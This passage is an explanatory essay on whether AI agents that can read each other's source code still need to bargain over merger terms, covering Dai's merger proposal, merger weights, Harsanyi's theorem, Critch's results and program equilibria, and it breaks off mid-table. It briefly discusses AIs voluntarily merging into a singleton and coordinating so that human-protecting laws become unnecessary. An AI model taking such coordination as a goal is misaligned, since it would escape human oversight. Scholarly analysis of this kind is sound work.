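# Does source-code transparency remove bargaining over merger terms between AI agents?

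## AI mergers, visible code and the bargaining problem

Two AI agents with different goals may both do better by merging than by fighting or trading. In a merger, the agents jointly build a successor agent, agree on what it will maximise, and transfer their resources to it. In a version proposed by the computer engineer Wei Dai in 2008, the successor maximises a weighted sum of the two agents' utility functions, which measure how much each agent wants each outcome. The merger weights, w_A and w_B, sum to 1. Where the goals conflict, a larger weight for one agent tends to mean more of what that agent wants, so each agent wants a high weight for itself.

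Humans would haggle over the terms of a merger. AI agents might have source-code transparency, which humans lack, meaning that each agent can read the other's program and verify that it is the one actually running. Such agents could look up each other's goals instead of guessing, and would find it hard to bluff, so perhaps they would have nothing left to bargain about.

AI agents that can read each other's source code would generally still have to bargain over merger terms. Transparency can let each agent check that the other will keep an agreement, and it can remove much of the uncertainty that slows human negotiation. But it doesn't determine which of the many agreements that would benefit both agents they should adopt. The main exception is a pair of agents whose programs already contain the same rule for dividing gains. They can find the rule in each other's code, apply it and proceed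 with the merger, but their designers or training process determined that rule before they met.

### Dai's merger proposal

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the futurist mailing list SL4, Dai (2008) considers two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts, and accept missed opportunities, because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid "some of these" costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation don't fully share its owners' aims.

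Dai thought two AIs could merge without the agency costs by creating a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing over all their information and physical assets to it. The original AIs would have to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed function. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. Dai added that, if this analysis is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

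Whether this would work matters for human safety. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that humans could live safely under whatever laws advanced machines use to keep the peace among themselves. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that machines able to merge their utility functions would not need such laws, so Hanson's hope has little basis.

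In the 2008 message, Dai lists bargaining among the costs of trade but doesn't specify whether merging avoids it. Dai also doesn't explain how the parents arrive at the "agreed upon utility function" that they then verify. In a closing note, Dai adds that the successor should also combine the parents' prior beliefs linearly, which means someone must choose another set of weights.

The terms can decide whether a merger happens. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. If they built a successor that maximised the sum of their utility functions, it would pursue whichever goal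 had the better chance of success, even if the difference were tiny, and drop the other. The AI with the poorer chance would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai thought it would agree only to a merger that gave it a chance of success close to 50%.

Differences in belief can cause the same problem. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents each values at 3 units. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. Acting separately, each expects 2.7 units from its own guess. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 units from trying it. It would therefore leave the safe alone, so neither AI would agree to create it.

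### What the agents bargain over

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the source of much of bargaining theory's vocabulary, describes a utility function as assigning a number to every prospect an agent might face, including gambles. Prospects the agent prefers get higher numbers, and a gamble's number is the average of the numbers for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's preferences don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, much as with temperature scales. One agent's 5 therefore can't be compared directly with another agent's 5, which affects what the merger weights mean.

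*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people delegate the timing of a meeting to AI assistants. There are three slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants name the same one.

| What the assistants name | Payoff to the first person | Payoff to the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
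| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs the two sides could reach together. Here, these are the four pairs in the table and, if the two sides can agree to randomise, every average of them. For example, a coin toss between slot 1 and slot 2 is worth 2 to each person. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible pairs at which neither side can gain without the other losing. It includes slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Slot 3 is not on the frontier because moving to slot 1 would help the first person without hurting the second.

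The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they don't agree, here 0 and 0. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any agreement needs everyone's consent, while each party can cause disagreement alone. A rational agent will therefore reject any deal that gives it less than its disagreement payoff. In the theory Kıbrıs surveys, a bargaining problem consists only of a feasible set and a disagreement point, so two negotiations that share both are treated as the same problem even if they differ physically.

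For two AIs considering a merger, the feasible set contains every outcome a successor could achieve with their pooled resources. The disagreement point is what happens if they stay separate, which might be peaceful trade or war.

Source-code transparency lets each agent read the other's code and verify that this code is what the other runs. Agents need both abilities, because one that could only read might receive a harmless-looking listing while the other side ran something else. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume perfect code-reading as an idealisation and leave relaxing it to future work. If agents have to bargain even when they can read each other perfectly, it's hard to see how reading less accurately would remove the need.

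### Courts and bargaining

Agents that want to cooperate have to bargain over which efficient outcome to aim for, and they have to enforce the result so that neither side cheats. Either task can be the only difficulty. In the scheduling example, the agents only have trouble choosing a slot, because once both expect slot 1, neither gains by turning up at another time. In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players can easily see which deal to make, but they have no way to enforce it.

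Dai's work on mergers was about enforcement, as Dai said explicitly in a 2009 online discussion. By then Dai had conjectured that agents can make the same cooperative deals by merging as by reading each other's code. Dai had also described a safeguard that lets two merging agents, A and B, transfer their resources to a successor without either taking a risk. They can program the successor to act exactly as A would if B fails to transfer its resources, to act exactly as B would if A fails to, and to carry out the joint plan only if both have transferred theirs.

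A commenter objected that none of this reduced the need for bargaining. Dai agreed. The aim was to "eliminate courts, not bargaining", and a solution that eliminated both would be better but might be too ambitious. The commenter pressed the point: an agreement is the solution to a bargaining problem, so how could Dai assume agreements without solving it? Dai answered that this was a separate problem, and that the proposal simply assumed that AIs have some way of reaching agreements. In an addition to that reply, Dai asked whether common knowledge of source code could help with bargaining in some way, and whether this was the insight that Dai had been missing. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

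### An argument that transparency settles the terms

One could argue for a firm yes to Dai's question from four premises. This reconstruction combines ideas from several sources, and neither Dai nor Nash made the argument in this form.

1. Each agent can read the other's goals, beliefs and resources.
2. Both agents therefore know the feasible set and the disagreement point.
3. A known bargaining problem has one rational division.
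4. Each agent can verify that the other will carry out that division.

If all four conditions hold, the agents have nothing left to negotiate. Each one independently works out the same division, finds the successor that would produce it, and helps build that successor.

The argument goes back to Nash's paper, which assumes two highly rational individuals, equal in bargaining skill, each with "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Human negotiators don't have that knowledge, but AI agents with transparent source code would come close. Nash also held that such a situation should have a definite value for each side, and that two rational people would agree to the outcome that delivers it, which is roughly premise 3.

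But Nash's unique solution depends on more than knowledge and rationality. It also requires conditions on what a solution must look like, one of which expresses the assumption of equal bargaining skill. Nash also considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Two AIs that could go to war don't meet that restriction, and their disagreement point in premise 2 may depend on what each threatens to do.

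The closest thing in print to this argument is a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, which LessWrong's *Values handshakes* reproduces. Alexander imagines a human-made AI that wants paperclips meeting an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. Both can predict who would win a war, so they have no need to fight. If they know and agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can both rewrite themselves into a successor that fills the universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. (This mix of products is not the same as merger weights of 0.6 and 0.4.) Shared knowledge of the odds appears to be enough to settle the terms.

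Source-code transparency removes only part of the bargaining. Suppose that each AI values the universe in proportion to the share that becomes its product, that a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40%. War is then worth 48% of the universe to the paperclip AI and 32% to the thumbtack AI. Peace saves the other 20%, so both sides prefer any split that gives paperclips between 48% and 68%. Alexander's 60-40 split divides the savings in proportion to military strength. Dividing them equally would give 58-42, and an even split of the whole universe is also in the range. The odds of winning and the destruction war would cause determine the range, but even if both AIs know these perfectly, each can prefer a different split within it. Alexander says loosely that the successor shares the parents' values in proportion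 to their strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever".

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises this doubt in general terms. Reasonable rules for choosing among efficient outcomes can lead to different choices. One rule may favour the outcome with the largest total payoff, and another a more equal outcome. AIs developed by separate teams could end up with different rules, and superhuman intelligence wouldn't necessarily reconcile them, because choosing a rule, like choosing an outcome, favours one side. According to the article, sufficiently reasonable agents might converge on a rule by thinking it through together, but there is no guarantee that development will produce such agents. The article also discusses the possibility that two developers build a single joint system instead of two rival ones. This would prevent bargaining between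 the AIs, but the developers would still have to choose among several workable agreements with different consequences for each of them.

The scheduling example shows how agents with visible code can end up with nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues study it as a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts. Suppose each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way if the opposing program is unconditionally committed to a different one. The best response is a program that always names the player's own favourite slot. Both players therefore submit such a program, and the meeting never happens. Both knew the payoffs, and the programs could read each other perfectly, but the players had no shared expectation about which slot to settle on and had to choose their programs before seeing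 the other's.

A defender of the four premises can reply that merging agents would read each other's code before committing, so the order matters as well as whether premise 3 is true. The following sections test the premises, starting with what the agents would be deciding when they set the weights.

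## How merger weights fix the division of gains

When two agents set the merger weights, they choose a point on the Pareto frontier. Suppose the successor of agents A and B could deliver any payoffs (x, y) to A and B respectively, where x is between 0 and 1 and y is at most 1 − x². The frontier is the curve y = 1 − x², which runs from (0, 1), the best outcome for B, to (1, 0), the best outcome for A.

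A set of this shape could come from dividing resources between the two goals. Suppose B's utility equals the fraction of resources the successor spends on B's goal, and A's utility equals the square root of the fraction it spends on A's goal. Each additional unit of resources then adds less to A's utility than the one before. If a quarter of the resources go to A's goal and the rest go to B's, A's utility is 0.5 and B's is 0.75, which is a point on the curve.

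The successor maximises w_A·x + w_B·y. Payoff pairs with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and higher totals correspond to lines further out. The successor picks the point where the furthest line that still reaches the feasible set touches it. All these lines are perpendicular to the vector (w_A, w_B). The line through the chosen point is also tangent to the frontier, so the weight vector is perpendicular to the frontier there.

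At a point on the frontier, when A gets slightly more, B loses 2x units for each unit A gains. The successor keeps giving A more until the weighted gain, w_A, equals the weighted loss, 2x·w_B. The ratio of w_A to w_B at the chosen point is therefore 2x : 1.

| A's weight | B's weight | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Resources spent on A's goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
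| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 2/3 or more | 1/3 or less | 1 | 0 | all |

The weights are a poor guide to how the resources are divided. Raising A's weight from a half to two thirds increases A's share from a quarter of the resources to all of them. Every weight for A from two thirds up leads to the same outcome, the corner (1, 0). Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that kinks elsewhere on a frontier also make a range of weights lead to the same outcome.

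Any efficient deal between A and B also corresponds to some pair of weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who jointly build a machine and must choose its policy, a complete plan for what it will do after anything it might observe. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected payoffs. (The proof assumes that the machine can randomise between policies, so the frontier has no inward dents.) Bargaining over weights is therefore mostly the same as bargaining over outcomes, except when the frontier has straight stretches.

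### Harsanyi's theorem

A successor could combine its parents' utilities in other ways, for instance by maximising whichever is lower. The usual reason for preferring a weighted sum is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Karni and Weymark (2024) give a careful modern statement of it in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. The theorem has three premises about how several individuals and a group rank lotteries over a finite list of outcomes.

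1. Each individual's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does the group's. One of these axioms, in the wording of *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, is that if one prospect is better than another, "adding a chance of a third prospect" to both doesn't change which is better.
2. If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group does too. If, in addition, some individual strictly prefers it, so does the group.
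3. For each individual there are two lotteries between which that individual is not indifferent but everyone else is.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant that does not affect any choice.

In a merger, the group's ranking is the successor's ranking. If A and B want a successor that maximises expected utility and never passes up a change that one of them wants and the other doesn't mind, they have agreed on the form of its goal but not on the weights. A successor with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 satisfies the premises as well as one with equal weights, and Treutlein notes that the theorem "leaves open how to choose the weights".

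Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, since it isn't obvious that utilities of this kind measure anyone's well-being. Two merging AIs can ignore that dispute because they need a function that both will accept, whether or not it measures anything of moral importance.

The agents can't avoid the choice of weights by staying separate, either. Treutlein studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't affect one another but might still each give some weight to the others' goals. Suppose that each agent's contribution adds to everyone's utility, and that each agent has a smooth frontier of its own. Treutlein shows that if the agents maximise differently weighted sums, the result is not Pareto optimal, because they miss gains from trade. For example, suppose that A can gain two units for every unit B loses, while B can gain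 one unit for every unit A loses. If A gains 2 this way, taking 1 from B, and B gains 1.5, taking 1.5 from A, each ends up half a unit ahead. Agents that want an efficient compromise therefore need a single set of weights even if they never build a joint successor.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

A utility function has no natural unit, so equal weights are not a neutral default, even for two agents that regard each other as equals. In the running example, equal weights give A 0.5 and B 0.75. Suppose A's programmers had doubled every number in its utility function. A's preferences would be the same, but the successor would now maximise 2x + (1 − x²), which keeps rising until x reaches 1. Equal weights would therefore give A everything and B nothing. To restore the original outcome, the agents would have to set the weights at 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

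The agents' preferences and the feasible outcomes are the same in both versions, so "equal weights" doesn't specify a deal until someone fixes the units. Similarly, Karni and Weymark point out that Harsanyi's theorem yields unique weights once one has chosen a utility function to represent each individual's preferences, but that different choices yield different weights. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a standard criticism of the theorem and shows that one can often identify the weights and utilities separately by giving up expected utility theory. Agents that insist on an ordinary expected-utility successor can't use this approach.

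Reading source code doesn't help much here. B may find that A's utility function returns 2 for A's favourite outcome, while B's own returns 1 for B's favourite. The difference could reflect only a programmer's arbitrary choice of numbers. If agents customarily added utility functions as written, any agent could improve its terms by rewriting its function in larger numbers before the meeting, without giving anything up. An opponent that saw the rewrite in the code could refuse to accept it, but it would then need some other view about which units are right.

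One candidate is to rescale each utility function so that the agent's worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Karni and Weymark defend a rule of this kind, called relative utilitarianism, with an impartiality axiom. Under this axiom, if one person prefers the first of two lotteries, another prefers the second by the same amount, and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. They measure strength of preference on the 0–1 scale, but acknowledge that using it to compare people is a normative judgement and don't claim it is the only possible measure. Two AIs could adopt this judgement, but it isn't part of either one's preferences, and the AI that did worse under it could propose another.

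Another candidate is to rescale the functions so that each has the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives an example, with two players who each choose between two actions, in which this rescaling would lead a rational agent to refuse the merger.

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Utility to player 1 | Utility to player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
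| a | a | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | −3 | −1 |
| b | a | −1 | 3 |
| b | b | −4 | 2 |

Without a merger, both players choose a and get 0. If all four outcomes count equally, the two utility functions already have the same variance, so rescaling them to equal variance doesn't change their relative size. The sum of utilities is largest when player 1 chooses b and player 2 chooses a, which gives player 1 −1. Player 1 can never get more than 0, so it has no reason to join. Rescaling each player's utilities to run from 0 to 1 fails in the same way, because both players' utilities span 4 units.

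Treutlein concludes that agents should first pick a point on the frontier and then derive the weights from it. This seems right for mergers, since neither parent will agree to a rule that might leave it worse off than staying separate. The best-known division rules in bargaining theory, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, work in this order, and changing units doesn't affect the outcomes they select. Those outcomes do depend on what each agent would get without a deal, so changing that fallback can change the weights.

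### Straight frontiers

In the running example, each point on the curve has its own perpendicular, so agreeing on the weights settles the outcome. Now suppose A and B are dividing a dollar, and each one's utility equals the amount it receives. The frontier is the straight line x + y = 1, which has the same perpendicular everywhere. The successor gives the whole dollar to A if A's weight is even slightly above a half, and to B if it is even slightly below. At exactly a half, every split has the same weighted sum, so the successor is indifferent among them, and A and B would still have to bargain over how to divide the dollar even after agreeing on the weights.

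They could get around this with a lottery over weights. The agents agree on a probability p, then draw at random while building the successor, giving A all the weight with probability p and B all the weight otherwise. A then expects p dollars and B expects 1 − p, so by varying p they can reach any point on the line, on average. A lottery can be worse than fixed weights, though. In the running example, a fair coin toss between the two ends of the curve is worth 0.5 to each agent, whereas equal weights give A 0.5 and B 0.75.

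Critch instead suggests altering the players' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier bends. A given pair of weights would then pick out a single point, with a tiny loss of utility. The agents could also keep the weights equal and add a tie-breaking rule, such as "split the dollar 60–40". In each case the agents still have to agree on a number, but it sets the lottery, the bend or the tie-break rather than the weights.

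Dai's paperclip and staple AIs face a straight frontier because at most one of them can reach its target of 60% of the universe. Suppose a successor devoted to paperclips would succeed with probability 0.9 and one devoted to staples with probability 0.88. The frontier is then the line from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.88). With equal weights, the successor ignores staples because 0.9 is greater than 0.88. If the staple AI's weight rises above about 0.506, the successor ignores paperclips. No weights make the successor strictly prefer a coin toss between the two plans, because the toss's expected utility is an average of the two plans' utilities and can't exceed the higher one.

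Dai concluded from this that two rational AIs might be unwilling to merge into a rational AI yet willing to merge into an "irrational" one, so we shouldn't expect AIs to stay within standard decision theory. That conclusion may be stronger than the example requires. If the parents toss the coin before they finish the successor, whichever successor they build is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. With a fair coin, the paperclip AI expects 0.45 and the staple AI 0.44. The parents still have to enforce the agreement so that the loser can't back out after seeing how the coin lands.

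They also have to choose how to weight the coin. Suppose that fighting would give each AI a 0.3 chance of reaching its goal. The paperclip AI would prefer merging to fighting if paperclips win the toss with a probability above about 0.33, and the staple AI would prefer merging if that probability is below about 0.66. The near-even chance that Dai had in mind is within this range, but so are many others, and each AI would prefer a weighting that favors its own goal.

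### When the agents disagree about the facts

So far A and B have had the same beliefs about the results of the successor's actions. Harsanyi's theorem relies on this, and Dai's locked safe shows what can go wrong without it. Each AI trusts its own guess at the combination and would pay to try it, but a successor with their averaged beliefs would leave the safe alone. That successor follows standard decision theory and still makes a choice neither parent would have made.

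Welfare economists know this as a conflict between two ways of respecting people's preferences. A group can respect what its members prefer beforehand, when each relies on their own beliefs, or what they prefer once the uncertainty is resolved, with a separate rule for handling uncertainty until then. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a group can do both when it faces only risk, but not under uncertainty in the ordinary sense. They say this limitation is essentially the failure of Harsanyi's theorems to extend from risk to uncertainty. In a voluntary merger, the parents' preferences beforehand are the ones that count, because that is when they decide whether to sign.

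Critch worked out what a successor must do to be Pareto optimal by those standards. At each step it should choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × (A's expected utility, by A's beliefs) + w_B × P_B × (B's expected utility, by B's beliefs),

where P_A is the probability that A's beliefs gave to everything the successor has observed so far, given what it did, and P_B is the same for B. Two things differ from a plain weighted sum. The successor never averages the parents' beliefs, and uses each parent's own beliefs to judge what is good for that parent. And it shifts weight over time towards the parent whose beliefs have better predicted its observations.

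Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each, and the successor sees something to which A had given probability 0.9 and B 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.45 and 0.05, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the parents' probabilities for a second observation are also 0.9 and 0.1, A's weight rises to about 0.99.

The weights change by the same arithmetic as beliefs under Bayes' rule, and Critch's proof explains why. Suppose a coin is flipped before anything else happens and lands heads with probability w_A. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and the successor's task is to satisfy A. If it lands tails, the same is true for B. The successor never sees the coin, so its expected score is exactly the weighted sum of what the two parents expect. The best plan for this imaginary problem is therefore also a Pareto-optimal plan for the real one. The successor would treat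 each observation as evidence about the coin, and its updated probability of heads is A's weight in the real problem. If the parents share the same beliefs, no observation favours either of them and the weights don't change, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

Suppose each AI values only its own dollar and whatever its own guess at the safe's combination wins. The successor judges each guess by the 90% confidence of the AI that made it. It values the guess at 2.7 units and the dollar at 2, so it tries both combinations.

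Shifting weights can also leave both parties expecting more than any fixed weights would. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see the cake as red and otherwise expects green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. A robot with fixed weights ignores the colour too. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, which is worth 20 to each, and otherwise gives one of them the whole cake. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that starts with equal weights and shifts them does this, because seeing red raises Alice's weight to 0.9, above the 2/3 at which she gets the whole cake.

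In effect, the robot settles a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else that either of them does, but whoever holds the stakes needs it to know whom to pay. AIs that disagree about physics or the location of resources could make many such bets, and a merger with fixed weights would forgo the gains from them. However, a parent with badly mistaken beliefs could end up with almost no weight in a successor that already holds all of that parent's resources. It would sign anyway, because it expects the other parent's beliefs to prove wrong.

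Critch's result requires each player to know what the other believes and to keep disagreeing. Readable source code would help each player learn the other's beliefs, but it might also remove some of the disagreement, since a player that finds evidence in the other's memory may change its mind. Critch mentions that a player might even accept a lower weight in exchange for the other's information.

The theorem specifies how the weights should change after the merger, but A and B still have to agree on the starting weights. In the cake example, any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 0.18 and 0.82) leads to the same bet, and each player expects 27. But if she starts at 0.1, a red cake raises her weight only to 0.5, so the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. Alice then expects 18 and Bob 29. This policy is also Pareto optimal, and Bob prefers it. Critch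 observes that a machine built to serve one player "without regard for" the other would also be Pareto optimal, although no one would expect two nations to agree on it. By Critch's own account, the theorem reduces the bargaining problem to the players' choice of a point on the Pareto frontier.

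## Why visible code can enforce a bargain without choosing it

Premise 4 of the argument that transparency settles the terms is that, once A and B have agreed on a point on the Pareto frontier, each can verify that the other will carry out the deal. The theory of program games largely supports this premise. But it casts doubt on premise 3, that a known bargaining problem has one rational division, because the method that enforces one deal would enforce a huge range of others equally well.

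### Programs that read each other

A computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004) built a theory on this double role in *Program Equilibrium*. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

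The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary game, both players defect and get 1. Suppose instead that both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

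Visible code makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fixed actions that form an equilibrium in the original game also form one in the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore the code they read.

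The exact-copy program is fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that slightly different versions written by people from different communities will defect against each other. AIs from separate developers would be unlikely to match character for character.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that tolerates such differences. The program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here S is the statement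 "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, so S would be true. The formal system can prove this from the FairBots' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that they still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. Oesterheld proves that several programs of this kind also cooperate with one another, including one that usually runs the other program and takes the same action. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

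These results assume a lot. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and warn that the computations might be intractably long. Cooper and colleagues add that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Still, language models can already play simple versions of these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote programs that parsed their opponents' code and adapted to it. Premise 4 seems safe as an idealisation, though it may be hard to satisfy in practice.

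### The commitment folk theorem

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious deal to enforce, but most games offer many. A program can enforce any of them by carrying out its part of the deal if the other program is a copy, and otherwise punishing the other player as severely as it can.

A player can't be punished below its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In a two-player game where players can randomise, the other player can hold it down to that level. Tennenholtz proved that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can reach it by acting independently and it gives each player at least its security level.

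*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended this to plans in which the players coordinate their actions through a lottery. For any finite two-player game, the paper constructs a single commitment game whose equilibria include every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least its security level. In this game, each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program that reads the other player's program, and the device selects an action depending on the other player's device. Players can also opt out and play the original game without committing.

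Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a game they call fight-or-relinquish.

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A player who fights gets at least 2, and a player whose opponent fights can't get more than 2, so each player's security level is 2. If one player relinquishes, the other gets 10, and a lottery over who relinquishes can divide those 10 units in any proportion. The feasible payoffs that give each player at least 2 form a triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). According to the theorem, the players can sustain every point in this triangle.

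The lottery has to be joint. If the players randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight or both relinquish. Their highest equal expected payoff is then 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8. A joint coin toss over who relinquishes gives each an expected payoff of 5.

To prove the theorem, Kalai and colleagues have each player submit a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole unit from the total, and use the result to select an outcome from the plan's lottery. Suppose both players name the fair lottery, in which player 2 relinquishes if the result is below 0.5 and player 1 relinquishes otherwise. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the total is 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so player 2 relinquishes.

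Neither player can bias this lottery. If player 2 picks its number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever number player 1 picks. Naming a different plan doesn't help either, because both players carry out their fallback actions when the plans differ. In this game each player's fallback is to fight, so a player who switches plans gets at most 2 against an opponent who fights. An 80–20 lottery, worth 8 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, is therefore as stable as the fair one. In other games, the fallback is whatever holds the other player to its security level, even if it lowers the payoff of the player who carries it out. In equilibrium the plans match, so neither player has to carry out its fallback.

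The players must choose their numbers before seeing each other's, since otherwise whoever went second could choose the result. Kalai and colleagues suggest a way around this for a lottery with two outcomes. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. As long as factoring such numbers remains hard, only the player who made the number knows how many primes it has, and they can prove it later by revealing the factors. The result of the lottery then depends on whether both players used the same number of primes.

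Other models produce much the same range of outcomes, so its breadth doesn't seem to come from a quirk of any one model. Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate one another, which makes them less sensitive to how each is written. If these programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above the security levels, but without one they can't reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) have two players condition their actions on each other's actions instead of on programs. Again, an outcome is stable when each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself.

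### The merge game

Dai conjectured that agents can reach the same cooperative deals by merging as by reading each other's code. In 2009, commenters on Dai's post about mergers stated the conjecture precisely and proved it.

A merge game can be defined from any ordinary two-player game. Each player names a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If the plans match, the players merge into a successor that carries out the plan. If the plans differ, there is no merger and each player carries out its own fallback. This is close to the construction in Kalai and colleagues' proof, except that one jointly built machine replaces the two players' commitment devices.

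In the commenters' first version of the merge game, a joint plan gave each player a separate strategy, and any randomising was independent. This made the game weaker than exchanging source code, where two programs can contribute random numbers to a joint lottery, much as in Kalai and colleagues' proof. The commenters fixed this by letting the plan be any lottery over combinations of the players' actions, which the machine could run without random numbers from the players.

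With that change, the two games sustain the same outcomes. In both games, every equilibrium gives each player at least its security level. In the code-swapping game, a player who would get less could submit a program that ignores the other's code and guarantees that level. In the merge game, the player could name a plan that the other player hasn't named, with a fallback that guarantees that level. Both games can also sustain any plan that gives each player at least its security level, because each player can threaten to hold the other to that level if their submissions don't match.

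Dai accepted the result and pointed out that, because of the safeguard described earlier, it still holds if each player waits until the machine exists before deciding whether to transfer its resources.

A merger may still be easier to verify than a deal between two separate programs, as Dai expected, but ease of verification doesn't affect which plan the parents should name.

### Every pair of weights is enforceable

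In the running example, A and B can reach any payoffs on or below the curve y = 1 − x². Suppose each could reduce the other to 0 by fighting, so both security levels are zero. By Kalai and colleagues' theorem, every point on the curve is then enforceable, and so is every pair of merger weights. They state the theorem for games with finitely many strategies but note that extending it to infinitely many is straightforward.

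A and B might each submit one of two programs. The first builds a successor that gives A and B equal weight if the other side has submitted the same program, and fights otherwise. The second follows the same rule, but its successor gives A a weight of 3/5 and B a weight of 2/5. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B submits the equal-weights program | B submits the 3/5–2/5 program |
| --- | --- | --- |
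| A submits the equal-weights program | 0.5, 0.75 | 0, 0 |
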